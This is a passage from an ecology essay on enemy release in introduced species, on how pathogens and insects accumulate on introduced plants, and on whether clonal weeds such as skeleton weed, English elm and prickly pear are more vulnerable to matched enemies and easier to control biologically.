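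The plants lost 6.55 times as much leaf area to herbivores in Europe as in Australia (95% confidence interval about 3 to 14). All 16 species had less damage in Australia, though the difference was statistically clear for only half. This is strong evidence of reduced damage but much weaker evidence that reduced damage makes plants invasive, because only six of the species appear on the list of invasive plants that Xirocostas and colleagues consulted, and the other ten also had less damage.

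Biological control provides some evidence that enemies can affect a plant's overall growth and reproduction. Xirocostas and colleagues cite an analysis by Stiling and Cornelissen in which introduced enemies could cut the weight and reproduction of weeds by more than 80%. But people choose these enemies because they are expected to do harm, so the average enemy that a plant leaves behind probably does less harm.

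Animals can lose enemies too. Bank voles reached Ireland through a single introduction in the south-west and have since spread by more than two kilometres a year. In *Longitudinal study of a rodent invasion reveals shifts in host pathogen interactions*, McManus, Galan and colleagues (2026) looked for bacterial and protozoan DNA in the spleens of 498 voles and 584 native wood mice. The voles' infections were consistent with enemy release in comparisons with both French voles and the Irish mice. The French comparison is rough because researchers in the two countries classified the animals' ages differently, and because the Irish voles probably came from Germany.

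### Evidence against release

The common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*, is native to Eurasia but reaches its highest known densities in New Zealand, with up to 34 nests per hectare. In *No Evidence of Enemy Release in Pathogen and Microbial Communities*, Lester, Bosch and colleagues (2015) expected to find fewer parasites and pathogens in New Zealand's wasps than in Europe's, because few wasps founded the population and the country has no native social wasps or bees that could infect them.

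Researchers collected 20 worker wasps from each of four countries, two in the native range (England and Belgium) and two in the introduced range (Argentina and New Zealand). They crushed each country's wasps together and used mass spectrometry to look for proteins from other organisms. They found signs of 131 kinds of microbe or parasite, including 39 in all four countries, and the number did not differ significantly between the two ranges. They attribute this to introduced wasps picking up infections from honeybees and other social insects.

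This result casts doubt on one version of enemy release but leaves others open. Some of the microbes may be harmless or even helpful, and some may have come from the wasps' food. The method also detected no viruses, although genetic tests found two in New Zealand wasps. Because Lester and colleagues pooled the wasps, the protein results can't show whether a pathogen infected one wasp in 20 or all of them. The most damaging enemies could still be missing from the introduced range. Lester and colleagues note that wasp numbers swing widely from year to year in England, possibly because of such an enemy, but are steadier in the introduced range.

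The wasps and voles may have had different results because the wasps arrived in countries full of honeybees, whose diseases they can catch, while the voles arrived in Ireland, where the only other woodland rodent was the wood mouse. This is a guess, since there is only one example of each.

Botanical gardens allow a different test, because they contain both introduced species that have escaped into the wild and ones that never have. Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants*, recorded leaf damage on 2,752 species in 15 European gardens. Leaf-chewing animals ate about as much of the escaped species as of the natives, while the introduced species that never escaped suffered less damage than the natives. The escaped species should have had the least damage of the three groups if low damage helps plants establish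 in the wild.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that herbivore release may fade as a plant becomes abundant and part of the local community. A single survey can't show whether the advantage faded or never mattered. The researchers also found no statistically clear difference when they compared the two groups of introduced plants directly. Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015) similarly concluded in *No release for the wicked* that release changes over time and is not associated with how invasive a plant is.

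Reviews of the wider literature are no more favourable to the enemy release hypothesis. Dickie and colleagues report that Heger and Jeschke found more evidence against it than for it, though some parts had more support than others. Dickie and colleagues also draw on a 2023 review by Brian and Catford, and conclude that invasive species often have fewer or less abundant pathogens than in their native range. But there is little evidence that these species have fewer generalist pathogens, suffer less damage than native species or outperform them as a result.

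This is compatible with the Australian results, because Xirocostas and colleagues compared each plant with members of its own species in Europe, not with its Australian neighbours. A species may lose less leaf in Australia than in Europe and still lose as much as the native plants around it, in which case release gives it no advantage over them.

A tally of studies also combines very different circumstances. Brian and Catford identified seven circumstances that affect release, including how closely an introduced species is related to native ones and how many times people have introduced it. Xirocostas and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about half of introduced species experience release. That figure reasonably summarizes a mixed literature, but it depends on which of the three findings each study counted as release.

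### Fifty years or a thousand?

Mitchell and colleagues used their 124 European plants to estimate how quickly introduced species acquire diseases. They compared the date each plant reached North America, or was first recorded there, with the number of fungi and viruses reported on it. Plants that arrived 400 years ago had six times as many pathogen species as those that arrived 40 years ago. The longest-established plants still had 60% fewer pathogen species than in Europe, and the rise showed no sign of levelling off.

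If the number of pathogens keeps growing by a constant percentage each year, a crude extrapolation suggests that the oldest arrivals would match their European totals in about another 180 years. If it grows by a constant number each year, they would need about another 650 years. Mitchell and colleagues, who also considered studies over shorter and longer periods, suggest that the process takes roughly a thousand years.

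Their study compared different plants at one time and did not follow any plant through the centuries, so something other than time could explain why the older arrivals had more pathogens. The most widespread plants were predicted to have 21 times as many pathogens as the least widespread, and plants with a history of agricultural use had over five times as many as those without. Neither factor explains the older arrivals' additional pathogens, though, because these plants did not occupy larger areas and were no more likely to have been farmed.

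Hawkes (2007), in *Are invaders moving targets*, combined published studies and found a much shorter period of release. As Xirocostas and colleagues summarise her results, release was greatest in plants introduced less than 50 years earlier, while plants present for 50 to 200 years suffered about as much from herbivores as members of their species in their native range.

The two estimates need not conflict, because one concerns the number of pathogen species and the other mostly concerns attack by herbivores. A few generalist insects that start eating a new plant could restore most of the damage within decades, but the plant could stay free of most of its old diseases for centuries if many of its specialist fungi remain on another continent. For a clone, the missing diseases may matter more, since any of them could turn out to be a matched enemy.

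Xirocostas and colleagues found no significant link between time since arrival and release among their 16 species (p = 0.13), and they cite a study of 35 species that also found none. With a sample as small as theirs, time would have had to account for about 25% of the variation between species to reach significance, and it accounted for about 16%. The sample was large enough to show that older arrivals occupied more of Australia, so a very strong effect of time on damage would probably have been visible too.

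Knotweed is still lightly attacked in Europe more than 150 years after it arrived, well beyond Hawkes's estimate of fifty years. This doesn't refute her estimate, which is an average. Mitchell and colleagues argue that recent arrivals uniformly have few pathogens, whereas long-established plants may have few or many, depending on which pathogens they have encountered. Enemies have more chances to arrive or adapt as time passes, but they may not do so.

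### How enemies accumulate on planted eucalypts

Eucalypts, a group of mostly Australian trees, have accumulated both old enemies that later reached them abroad and local enemies that spread to them from other plants. *Combining a Climatic Niche Model of an Invasive Fungus* reports that foresters have planted more than 20 million hectares of eucalypts. These plantations have been closely watched because pests cost their owners money.

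Old enemies are catching up with introduced plants faster than they used to. *New Communities on Eucalypts Grown Outside Australia* (Mansfield, 2016) lists more than 40 Australian eucalypt insects that had reached at least one other country. The first sap-sucking species to spread took more than 90 years to reach ten countries, while the most recent took eight years. A gall-forming insect, *Leptocybe invasa*, spread to 39 countries in little more than 15 years. Mansfield attributes this faster spread to faster transport, more trade and the expansion of eucalypt plantations. If she is right, estimates based on plants that crossed the Atlantic centuries ago may overstate how long release will last for plants introduced today.

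Some enemies travel more easily than others. Few Australian wood-boring insects have spread widely, presumably because quarantine rules restrict the movement of untreated wood. Sap-suckers and gall-formers have been much more successful at spreading.

South Africa's large plantations of eucalypts, pines and Australian acacias allow a comparison of the two routes. In *Ecological disequilibrium drives insect pest and pathogen accumulation in non-native trees*, Crous, Burgess and colleagues (2016) used decades of plantation surveys to count the insects and pathogens that harm each group of trees.

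| | Eucalypts | Pines | Acacias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of large-scale planting | 1828 | 1825 | 1864 |
| All recorded enemies | 45 | 28 | 25 |
| Pathogens from outside South Africa | 23 | 7 | 7 |
| Native South African insects | 10 | 10 | 14 |

The remaining enemies were foreign insects and native pathogens. Pines had been planted the longest and covered the most land, but eucalypts had far more enemies, so neither planting date nor plantation area explains the totals.

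Native relatives seem to matter more, at least for native pathogens. Southern Africa has no native members of the pine family, and after almost 200 years of plantations only one native pathogen had attacked the pines, a root-rot fungus that infects many unrelated trees. Eucalypts belong to the myrtle family, which has 25 native tree species in the region. A fungus that lives on one of these, the water berry, now causes serious stem cankers on eucalypts. North-west Spain already had a native pine, and an introduced pine there acquired two native pine-specific pathogens in less than 70 years.

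Native insects were much less selective than foreign ones and did relatively little harm. Half of those on pines and eucalypts attacked both, and almost a quarter fed on all three groups of trees. No foreign species attacked more than one group, but some devastated the trees they reached. A plantation could therefore acquire ten native species and remain healthy, then suffer badly from a single species from the trees' original range.

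Mansfield found that local insects dominate on eucalypts in the tropics, while Australian ones dominate in temperate countries. Brazil has many native trees of the myrtle family, whose insects moved readily onto eucalypts. Europe and North America have few such trees, so most of the specialist insects attacking eucalypts there have come from Australia. No local gall-forming insect had colonised eucalypts outside Australia, probably because gall-formers depend on very particular hosts. *Leptocybe invasa* may have spread so quickly partly because it had no local competitors.

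An old enemy can also do more damage abroad than it did at home. The insects that follow eucalypts abroad may leave behind the parasitic wasps that attack them in Australia, so they can benefit from enemy release themselves. By contrast, local predators helped prevent the knotweed psyllid from establishing. Damage also depends on growing conditions. According to *Teratosphaeria stem canker of Eucalyptus*, one leaf fungus devastates eucalypt plantations both in Australia and abroad but causes no significant damage in natural forests. If the fungus were absent from a new country, eucalypts there would have one fewer enemy, but that would not necessarily explain why wild trees did well.

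Plants can acquire enemies abroad that later threaten them at home. Myrtle rust, a South and Central American fungus, spread from local trees to planted eucalypts and has since reached Australia. The black maize beetle is a minor pest of eucalypts in its native South Africa but one of the most damaging pests of Tasmanian blue gum plantations in Australia.

The South African trees also show that release is a poor predictor of invasion. Pines seem to have benefited most from a lack of native pathogens, but acacias are generally considered the most aggressive invaders. Crous and colleagues point to the acacias' other advantages, including huge stores of seed in the soil, rapid growth and root bacteria that supply them with nitrogen from the air.

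### Growing faster than the damage

Dickie and colleagues offer a rival account, in which many invaders carry a heavy load of generalist enemies but outgrow the damage. This account depends on the way fast-growing plants use their resources. Such plants often invest little in defence, which makes them good food, but they replace lost leaves and shoots quickly. Some may also tolerate damage in other ways, for instance by increasing photosynthesis in the remaining leaves.

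The enemies may even help the invader by spreading to native plants that cope less well. Suppose that, before losses to enemies, a native plant can increase by at most 10% a year and an invader by 50%. If a shared insect removes 5% of each a year, both can grow. But the insects multiply by feeding on the invader, until they remove 20% of each plant a year. The invader can still grow by about 30%, while the native shrinks by about 10%. Ecologists call this apparent competition, because the invader seems to be crowding out the native, but the harm comes through a shared enemy.

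Those figures are invented, but Dickie and colleagues got the same result from a standard population model. In their simulation, the native plant lived alongside its enemies until the invader arrived, then declined sharply. It declined even though the two plants did not compete for space or food and the native could reach a higher density than the invader without enemies.

The model shows that the process is possible but doesn't establish that it is common. Some supporting evidence comes from experiments with mixed plantings, where invasive plants had more herbivores than native ones and suffered more from them. In other experiments, soil enemies harmed invaders growing alone but had a neutral or positive net effect on invaders growing alongside native plants. An invader that has already displaced its neighbours might therefore lose this advantage. Dickie and colleagues accept that the process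 is unlikely in slow-growing or sparse invaders, which don't feed enough enemies to affect other plants.

The two accounts predict different changes over time. An invader that succeeds through enemy release should weaken as enemies accumulate, whereas one that succeeds by spreading generalist enemies to its neighbours should gain a larger advantage as those generalists accumulate. Experiments that remove enemies in the introduced range could also distinguish the two accounts. Enemy release predicts that removal should do little for the invader, which has few enemies to lose, while the rival account predicts that it should help native plants more than the invader.

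Both accounts could apply to the same plant, which might escape its specialists at first and later outgrow the damage from generalists. Knotweed certainly grows fast, but it is less clear that it carries a heavy load of enemies, since herbivores eat much less of it in Europe than in China. Testing the rival account, however, requires comparing the damage to knotweed with the damage to the European plants around it.

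Fast growth is also a less reliable defence against an enemy matched to the clone than against generalists. A clone that can replace a fifth of its leaves every year still can't outgrow a disease that kills whole ramets, roots included, faster than it produces new ones.

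## What happens when a matched enemy reaches a successful clone?

Skeleton weed (*Chondrilla juncea*), a relative of the dandelion, had been spreading in Australia for half a century when researchers released a rust fungus against it in the early 1970s. The rust could infect the most common form of the weed but not all of the others. The forms belonged to one species, grew in one region and were exposed to the same rust, so comparing how they fared separates the effect of genotype from that of species.

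### Skeleton weed before the rust

Skeleton weed comes from the Eurasian steppe. It multiplies without sex in two ways, by making seed through apomixis and by sprouting from buds on its roots. *Biological control of skeleton weed*, a history by Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, dates the first Australian record to 1917. The weed spread through the south-eastern wheat belt from the 1920s to the 1940s and cut yields sharply. By the 1950s people considered it the worst weed in the country.

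By the time McVean described skeleton weed in *Ecology of Chondrilla Juncea L. in South-Eastern Australia* (1966), it occupied most of Australia's wheat belt. He thought climate limited its range, because the plant needs hot summers to flower and enough soil moisture to set seed. In 1966, skeleton weed would have looked like good evidence that a plant can reproduce asexually without harm.

Hill and Groves (1973) distinguished three forms in south-eastern Australia, A, B and C, mainly by the shape of the leaves at the base of the plant. Each form kept its leaf shape in a wide range of environments, and seedlings had the same form as their parents for two generations. We would expect this if each form were a clone, but leaf shape can't prove it, since one form might include several clones that look alike.

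The weed is much more varied where it is native. Chaboudez (1994), in *Patterns of Clonal Variation in Skeleton Weed*, compared the enzymes of offspring raised from one plant at each of 123 sites in central Turkey and found 91 clones, none of them widespread. If a single clone had made up even 10% of the plants, it should have turned up at about 12 sites. A rust that attacks common clones could keep any one of them from taking over in Turkey. But the contrast with Australia could also arise because few plants reached Australia.

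### One form declined and two spread

The rust, *Puccinia chondrillina*, came to Australia from Italy in 1971, according to UC Riverside. Researchers imported a gall mite the same year and also released a gall midge, a small fly whose larvae cause swellings on the plant.

Burdon, Groves and Cullen (1982), in *The impact of biological control on the distribution and abundance of Chondrilla*, followed the three forms from 1968, three years before the rust arrived, to 1980. Form A, which had been the most widespread, became less abundant, while Forms B and C extended their range. Burdon and colleagues attributed Form A's decline to several of the introduced enemies together and considered the rust the most aggressive of them.

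A general change in the wheat belt, such as a drought or a new way of farming, would not easily explain this pattern, because it should have affected all three forms. It is harder to rule out that Forms B and C were spreading anyway, since they may have arrived later than Form A, or started in fewer places, and still had room to expand. The mite and the midge also make it hard to tell how much of the field decline the rust caused.

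Burdon and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with the rust alone, using Forms A and C, which differ most in appearance. They used a replacement series, which varies the proportion of each form but keeps the total number of plants the same. Without the rust, the two forms competed equally. When they regularly infected Form A, its dry weight fell substantially, and the dry weight of Form C, which the rust can't infect, rose by at least 10%.

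This experiment is a clear demonstration of a matched enemy. Form A held its own against Form C when the rust was absent, so it had no general weakness that Form C lacked. Form C gained 10% because its neighbours were sick. If it could repeat that gain every year, it would weigh 2.6 times as much after ten years. The experiment did not include Form B, so the evidence that the rust helped Form B spread comes only from the field.

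Form C may also have protected the remaining Form A plants. In Lively's model, the rust should decline once Form C has replaced enough of the susceptible plants. A susceptible clone should therefore last longer among resistant neighbours, although they also compete with it for space.

### How large were the losses?

Researchers introduced the same rust, gall mite and gall midge in California, and Supkoff, Joley and Marois (1989) found that the density of skeleton weed fell by between 56.3% and 87.2% at three sites. Changes in density were most closely associated with rust attacks on young plants in early spring, and Supkoff and colleagues thought that the rust did the most damage, as it had in Europe and Australia. These are comparisons over time, so weather or farming could account for part of the fall.

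Even at the worst-hit site, about 13% of the plants remained. Losing 87% of a crop would be a catastrophe for a wheat farmer, but this weed regrows from its roots, so the survivors could recover if the rust ever disappeared. McFadyen (1998) says in *Biological Control of Weeds* that successful control never eradicates its target, so "collapse" usually means that a plant becomes much scarcer.

### Looking for a second match

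The rust harmed one form of skeleton weed without ridding Australia of the species. *BCPC Weeds Conference 1985 Session 4A* reports more generally that biological control had decimated some weed populations while other types of the same species escaped damage. This is a poor result for weed control, because one clone replaces another. A few extra clones were enough to prevent a general decline in the species, even though none of them needed sex to reproduce.

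Researchers then looked for enemies to match the other forms. A paper in conference proceedings put online by the University of Georgia describes a search in Greece and Turkey for rust strains suited to the Australian forms. Such searches exploit the same uniformity that makes monocultures vulnerable. Because a clone has one set of defences, anyone trying to harm it has only that set to defeat, but they have to start again for each new clone.

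Resistance could also vary among plants that look alike. In *Genetic variation of an asexual invasive plant in resistance to biological control*, Campanella, Mundt and McEvoy (2007) questioned the common assumption that introduced asexual plants have too little genetic variation to adapt. They took nine clones of skeleton weed from places where the weed already resisted the rust, and exposed them to the rust and the gall mite in a common garden. An asexual species can therefore still respond to a matched enemy if it includes resistant clones.

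Skeleton weed thrived for 54 years before people introduced the rust, and it might have thrived much longer without it. They chose a damaging pathogen, carried it across the world and released it where its host was abundant, whereas plantation trees accumulated enemies gradually. People have tried much the same with knotweed, but the psyllid has so far failed to establish. The skeleton weed case shows that a matched enemy can harm a successful clone, but it offers little evidence of how often one would arrive by itself.

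### A Roman elm

The English elm's enemy reached it by accident. The tree was once one of the most familiar in the English countryside and could grow more than 45 metres tall. In *English elm is a 2,000-year-old Roman clone*, Gil, Fuentes-Utrilla and colleagues (2004) concluded from DNA and historical records that the Romans took a single clone from Italy to the Iberian peninsula, and from there to Britain, to support and train their vines.

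BBC News' *English elm 'brought by Romans'* reports that the team found almost no difference in DNA between trees from Britain, Spain and Italy. This fits the Roman author Columella's description, from about AD 50, of using the Atinian elm of Italy for vines. That tree also reproduces asexually. The DNA is good evidence that the trees belong to one clone, with the same caution about markers as for knotweed. But it can't show who carried the tree to Britain or when, so the figure of 2,000 years depends heavily on the texts.

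The English elm spreads by suckers, new shoots from its roots, and does not set seed. Gil and colleagues credit this combination with preserving the clone unaltered for 2,000 years. If they are right, the elm prospered for far longer than knotweed has been in Europe, though people helped it spread by planting it.

### Dutch elm disease

Dutch elm disease is caused by a fungus that bark beetles carry from tree to tree, and that can also spread between neighbouring trees through their roots. The fungus blocks the vessels that carry water, so the leaves wilt and the tree often dies. A first epidemic reached Britain in the 1920s and killed a minority of the elms. In the 1960s, a more aggressive relative of the fungus arrived on imported timber. The outbreak of the 1970s killed more than 25 million trees in Britain, and Gil and colleagues say it hit the English elm hardest.

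The English elm, a clone, came through one epidemic of Dutch elm disease fairly well. With the same defences, it could not withstand the next, which was caused by a different pathogen. In 1950, the elm's record, even against this disease, would have given good reason to think it safe.

The fungus usually leaves the roots alive, and they send up new suckers. Wikipedia's *Dutch elm disease* says the suckers rarely grow taller than about five metres before the fungus attacks again. Dunedin City Council, which looks after elms in New Zealand, describes the species in England as mostly regrowth that usually becomes infected. Pando would face the same problem if a matched enemy ever settled in the grove.

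Hedges kept low by clipping have stayed healthy for decades, probably because the beetles seldom visit such small growth. The clone therefore survives in many hedgerows, though hardly any of it grows into trees. Brighton had about 15,000 mature elms of various kinds in 2005, which survive largely because people find and remove infected wood.

Whether the clone has collapsed depends on whether one counts ramets or large trees. The number of ramets might not have fallen much, since one dead tree can produce many suckers, but almost all the large trees are gone. Beetles that breed in elm bark, birds that nest in tall trees and people who like the view all need the large trees.

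### How much of the loss was due to cloning?

An elm is susceptible because of its own genes, and it would be just as susceptible if every other elm in the country were different. Dunedin City Council therefore can't be right to attribute the elm's susceptibility simply to its complete lack of genetic diversity. Uniformity can, however, make all the trees susceptible at once. Gil and colleagues more carefully suggest that the dominance of this one susceptible variety may have helped the disease spread quickly.

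Even this may exaggerate the role of cloning. Dutch elm disease killed tens of millions of American elms, although the species reproduces sexually and is genetically varied. Wych elm, which also grows from seed, died in large numbers in Britain. Genetic variety offered little protection, presumably because very few of the trees had defences that worked against the fungus. The fungus is closer to a specialist on elms than to an enemy matched to one genotype.

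Suppose resistance is rare, and the fungus can kill, say, 95% of elm genotypes and reaches every tree. A country with a random mixture of elms would lose about 95% of them. A country with one clone, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of losing all its elms and a 5% chance of losing none. Uniformity would change the spread of possible losses but not the average.

If the fungus could kill only 20% of genotypes, cloning would matter much more. A mixture of genotypes would lose at most a fifth of its trees, and the disease might not spread at all, whereas a country planted with a single clone would have a one in five chance of losing every tree. So how much harm cloning does depends on how common resistance is among the elms that might have grown in the clone's place.

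Some close relatives of the English elm tolerate the aggressive fungus. Many botanists now treat the English elm as a variety of field elm (*Ulmus minor*), and *English Elm (Ulmus minor / Ulmus procera)* cites a 2015 paper by Martín, Solla and colleagues on seven tolerant field elm clones registered in Spain. If the Romans had happened to choose a clone like one of these, Britain might have kept its elms, and uniformity would have helped. A mixed population of field elms might have kept its few tolerant trees, whose seedlings could eventually have replaced the dead ones, but the English elm was not tolerant and had no seedlings.

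Cloning may also have helped the disease spread through the roots. Suckers from one root system often stay connected, so the fungus can travel along a hedgerow without a beetle. This route depends on physical connection rather than shared defences, so genetically identical trees planted well apart would lack it. Cloning therefore probably made the epidemic in Britain somewhat faster and recovery much harder, but most of the initial deaths would probably have occurred in a varied population too.

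### Prickly pear

Prickly pear shows that an introduced plant can collapse without a matched enemy. By the 1920s these American cacti had overrun about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. *Biological control of weeds in Australia* (Cullen, 2023) describes the campaign against them as the country's first major programme of biological control. Researchers released the moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* from Argentina in 1926, and its caterpillars ate through the pads and destroyed most of the infestation within about a decade.

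Cloning may not have made much difference to how badly the moth damaged the prickly pear. The plant can spread by broken pads as well as by seed, but the moth eats many species of prickly pear, so it didn't need to match one genotype. The cactus had no specialist enemy until the moth arrived, and a more varied stand would probably have suffered much the same fate.

The same moth has done less well in South Africa. According to Panta, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2024), in *Traits of insect herbivores and target weeds*, a long-term evaluation found that a sap-sucking cochineal insect was responsible for controlling one species of prickly pear there, after people had credited the moth for decades. A paper in the University of Georgia's collection partly attributes the difference between South Africa and Australia to ants, which eat the moth's eggs.

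An enemy may do far more damage after release than the plant originally escaped, so the moth's success in Australia does not prove that prickly pear had spread because it lacked the moth. Müller-Schärer and Schaffner (2008), in *Classical biological control*, illustrate this with a beetle released against leafy spurge, another weed. The beetle can reach hundreds of adults per square metre in the introduced range but is usually at least 100 times scarcer in the native range, so it is unlikely to have controlled the plant there.

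### Are asexual weeds easier to control?

Skeleton weed, elm and prickly pear are single cases that people remember because the losses were spectacular. Biological control provides a less biased sample, because researchers have released enemies against many weeds and recorded failures as well as successes. If genetic uniformity makes a plant vulnerable, asexual weeds should be easier to control than sexual ones.

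Burdon and Marshall (1981), in *Biological control and the reproductive mode of weeds*, compared the degree of control in 81 biological control attempts with each weed's main mode of reproduction. They found that effective control was significantly more common for asexual weeds than for sexual ones. They argued that researchers had badly underestimated the importance of a weed's genetic structure, although its importance for disease in crops was well known.

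But the 81 attempts may not be independent tests. McFadyen reports general agreement that success in one country greatly increases the chance of success in another. If several attempts targeted the same weed, that weed's outcome counts several times. The results also depend on which weeds people chose to attack, which enemies they used, and how they judged success.

In 1995, Chaboudez and Sheppard published a reanalysis, *Are particular weeds more amenable to biological control?* According to *Choosing the target weed*, they objected that the weeds in the original sample were unrepresentative and that the conclusion depended on a correlation alone. Panta and colleagues cite the reanalysis as finding that the success of biological control did not depend on how a weed reproduced.

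McFadyen wrote in a review that people had judged sexual plants hard to control because of their genetic variation, but that further analysis had shown this to be untrue. That conclusion is too strong if the later analysis only failed to find a link. With noisy records of success and a modest number of weeds, a real difference could easily go undetected, especially if a weed's uniformity matters for some enemies and not for others.

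### Later comparisons

The difference reappeared in two larger studies. Paynter and colleagues (2012), in *Plant traits predict the success of weed biocontrol*, compiled data on how much biological control had reduced 80 species of weed. They looked for the combination of traits that best predicted the reduction, and tested its predictions on weeds they had left out. Three traits were enough: whether the weed reproduced sexually or asexually, whether it lived in water or wetland, and whether it was a major weed in its native range. Control seemed highly effective against asexual water plants that were not major weeds in their native range. Most programmes against weeds with the opposite traits had made no substantial difference.

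Panta and colleagues used a world catalogue of releases against weeds up to 2012, with outcomes updated to 2021. Of the 881 releases with usable information on impact, 199 (23%) caused heavy damage, meaning that the weed needed no other control. Releases against weeds that reproduce only vegetatively, by fragments or shoots, caused heavy damage most often. Those against weeds that reproduce only by seed most often had little or no effect. The association was statistically strong (p < 0.0001).

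How a weed reproduced made no detectable difference to whether the enemy established itself (p = 0.81). This fits the case of the knotweed psyllid, which seems to be hindered more by predators and climate than by the plant. An enemy may be no more likely to establish itself on a clone, but may do more harm once it has.

Unfortunately, neither result isolates the effect of genetic uniformity. Many plants that reproduce only vegetatively live in water, where pieces can float away and start new stands, and biological control generally works better there. Suppose enemies cause heavy damage in 50% of releases against water weeds and 20% of those against land weeds, however they reproduce. If 60% of the releases against vegetative weeds, but only 5% of those against seed-producing weeds, involve water plants, the rates will be

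vegetative: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%

by seed: 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 20% = 21.5%

With these invented figures, vegetative weeds would look almost twice as easy to control even though reproduction had no effect. Panta and colleagues tested each trait separately because they had too few releases to study combinations reliably. Water hyacinth also dominates their data on water plants, as the target of 118 of the 243 releases against aquatic and riverside weeds. Paynter and colleagues included habitat and reproduction in the same model and analysed species instead of releases, so their result is better evidence that habitat alone doesn't explain the difference.

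### Seeds or uniformity?

A plant that makes no seed has no store of seeds in the soil. If insects strip every plant in a field, a weed with a large seed bank can return the following year, whereas one without seeds has to regrow from leftover fragments. Vegetative weeds might therefore be easier to control even if every plant had a different genotype.

Apomictic weeds could help separate these explanations, because they produce seed but their offspring are clones. They should be about as easy to control as weeds that spread only by fragments if uniformity is what matters, and about as hard to control as sexual weeds if the lack of a seed bank is what matters. But Panta and colleagues put apomictic and sexual seeds in the same category, so their study compares plants with and without seeds more than it compares uniform plants with varied ones. Paynter and colleagues counted apomictic plants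 as asexual, which comes closer to the right comparison but still groups them with plants that have no seeds.

The type of enemy also matters, because the argument about uniformity applies to enemies that do better on some genotypes than on others. McFadyen notes that pathogens are often specific to a single species or even a single strain of weed, while Müller-Schärer and Schaffner report that some control agents clearly distinguish between genotypes and others don't. The largest comparison, by Panta and colleagues, covered only insects and mites, and left the mites out of its analysis of impact. It therefore doesn't include the skeleton weed rust, the agent that best fits the argument.

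Sex doesn't always produce more resistant plants, either. Müller-Schärer and Schaffner summarise a review of crosses between species that differed in resistance. The hybrids were at least as susceptible as the less resistant parent in 56% of cases, intermediate in 29%, and similar to the resistant parent in only 15%. Bohemian knotweed may be one of these more susceptible hybrids, since the latest line of psyllids does better on it than on either of its parents.

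On balance, asexual weeds seem easier to control, although the 1995 reanalysis conflicts with this and the size of the difference is uncertain. It is much less certain that uniformity is the reason. A better test would include only pathogens, compare apomictic weeds with sexual ones that also produce seed, and count each weed once. It would also record how many clones each weed had where people tried to control it, because "asexual" can mean a single genotype, as in the English elm, or as many as the 91 Chaboudez found in Turkey.

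## When has uniformity been safe?

In biological control, people look for an enemy that will harm a particular plant. Most clones never face that kind of search, so it also matters whether uniform populations ordinarily carry more disease than diverse ones.

### Does diversity usually protect?

In a 2012 review, King and Lively described the protective effect of diversity as conventional wisdom. Lively (2016) cites that review for evidence that diversity can reduce the spread of disease. Gibson and Nguyen thought biologists had long accepted the idea at face value. They pooled 102 studies of 81 host-parasite combinations and separated experiments from surveys of natural populations, in which nobody had controlled the hosts' diversity.

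| | Studies | Parasitism in more diverse populations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop experiments | 55 | 51% lower | 42% to 58% lower |
| Experiments with other hosts | 24 | 18% lower | 1% to 32% lower |
| Surveys of natural populations | 22 | No clear correlation (r = −0.03) | r from −0.21 to 0.15 |

The result for crops is probably a best case. In 54 of the 55 studies, researchers already knew how resistant each variety was, and more than half of the uneven mixtures leaned towards resistant varieties. Part of the benefit may therefore come from adding resistant plants, which would help even if the disease spread just as easily among the others. In most of the experiments with other hosts, researchers assembled the populations without knowing which members were resistant. Mixing crop varieties may halve disease, but earlier analyses that Gibson and Nguyen cite found that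 mixtures yield only about 2% to 4% more than single varieties.

It is unclear how far either result applies to knotweed or aspen. The experiments outside farming mostly used invertebrates, especially social insects and water fleas. Only three used plants, and none of those found a large benefit.

Diversity may still have an effect in natural populations, despite the lack of an overall correlation there. Some surveys found strong negative correlations and others strong positive ones. Gibson and Nguyen draw on an explanation by Meagher, who studied parasitic worms in deer mice on islands in Michigan. If parasites mostly attack common genotypes, they stop any one genotype from taking over, so places with many parasites may end up with more diverse hosts. Diversity could then protect every population and still be greatest where parasites are most common.

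This can happen only if the hosts evolve in response to their parasites. On islands, where a few founders often determine how diverse a population is, less diverse populations did tend to have more parasites (r = −0.46). So did less diverse populations of threatened species (r = −0.54), although the data covered only three species. Gibson and Nguyen added both comparisons after planning their study, so these results are more tentative. But a clone that people have carried to a new continent resembles an island population, because its uniformity also comes from having few founders. The weak overall correlation in nature is therefore not very reassuring for introduced clones.

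*Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems* (Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King, 2019) found a similar average benefit in 67 comparisons from 23 studies, none of them on crops. The two analyses share 14 experimental studies, so they only partly confirm each other. Ekroth and colleagues found that diversity protected against microparasites, such as bacteria and viruses, but not against larger parasites, whereas Gibson and Nguyen found no clear difference between the two.

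Paplauskas combined the two data sets and found no benefit where the hosts' diversity had arisen naturally (a standardised difference of 0.03, compared with −0.29 overall). He concluded that diversity helps only against parasites that infect a single host species, whereas Ekroth and colleagues found a benefit regardless of host range.

Another of his results bears on the claim that uniformity makes losses more extreme. Among hosts that reproduce asexually, infection levels varied about half as much, relative to their average, between diverse populations as between uniform ones. This is what we would expect if each uniform population is either susceptible to the local parasite or escapes it. However, diversity had no effect on variability in the data as a whole, and how the hosts reproduce was the only one of eight additional factors he tested that affected variability.

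On average, then, diversity gives some protection, but how much depends heavily on the hosts and their parasites. The average also can't explain why one clone lasts for centuries and another collapses.

### What keeps a clone safe

A clone's safety depends on whether a matched enemy appears, how far it spreads and whether the losses are permanent. Five conditions help:

1. No matched enemy is present.
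2. Matched enemies elsewhere can't easily arrive and establish themselves.
3. Local enemies adapt to the clone slowly.
4. The clone grows in separate stands, so an enemy that reaches one may not reach the rest.
5. New growth or new clones can replace what is lost.

If no matched enemy is present yet and the yearly risks are small, the other conditions combine roughly as

yearly risk of ruin = (a + l) × s × f

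where a is the chance that a matched enemy arrives in a given year, l is the chance that a local enemy becomes matched, s is the chance that the enemy then spreads through nearly all the stands, and f is the chance that nothing replaces them.

If a is 1.5%, l is 0.5%, s is one half and f is 1, the yearly risk is 1%. A perfect quarantine would reduce a to zero and the risk to 0.25%, but no quarantine could lower it further, because local enemies might still adapt. Under this formula, a clone can be fairly safe without meeting every condition. Matched enemies can arrive often, provided they rarely spread or the losses are easy to replace.

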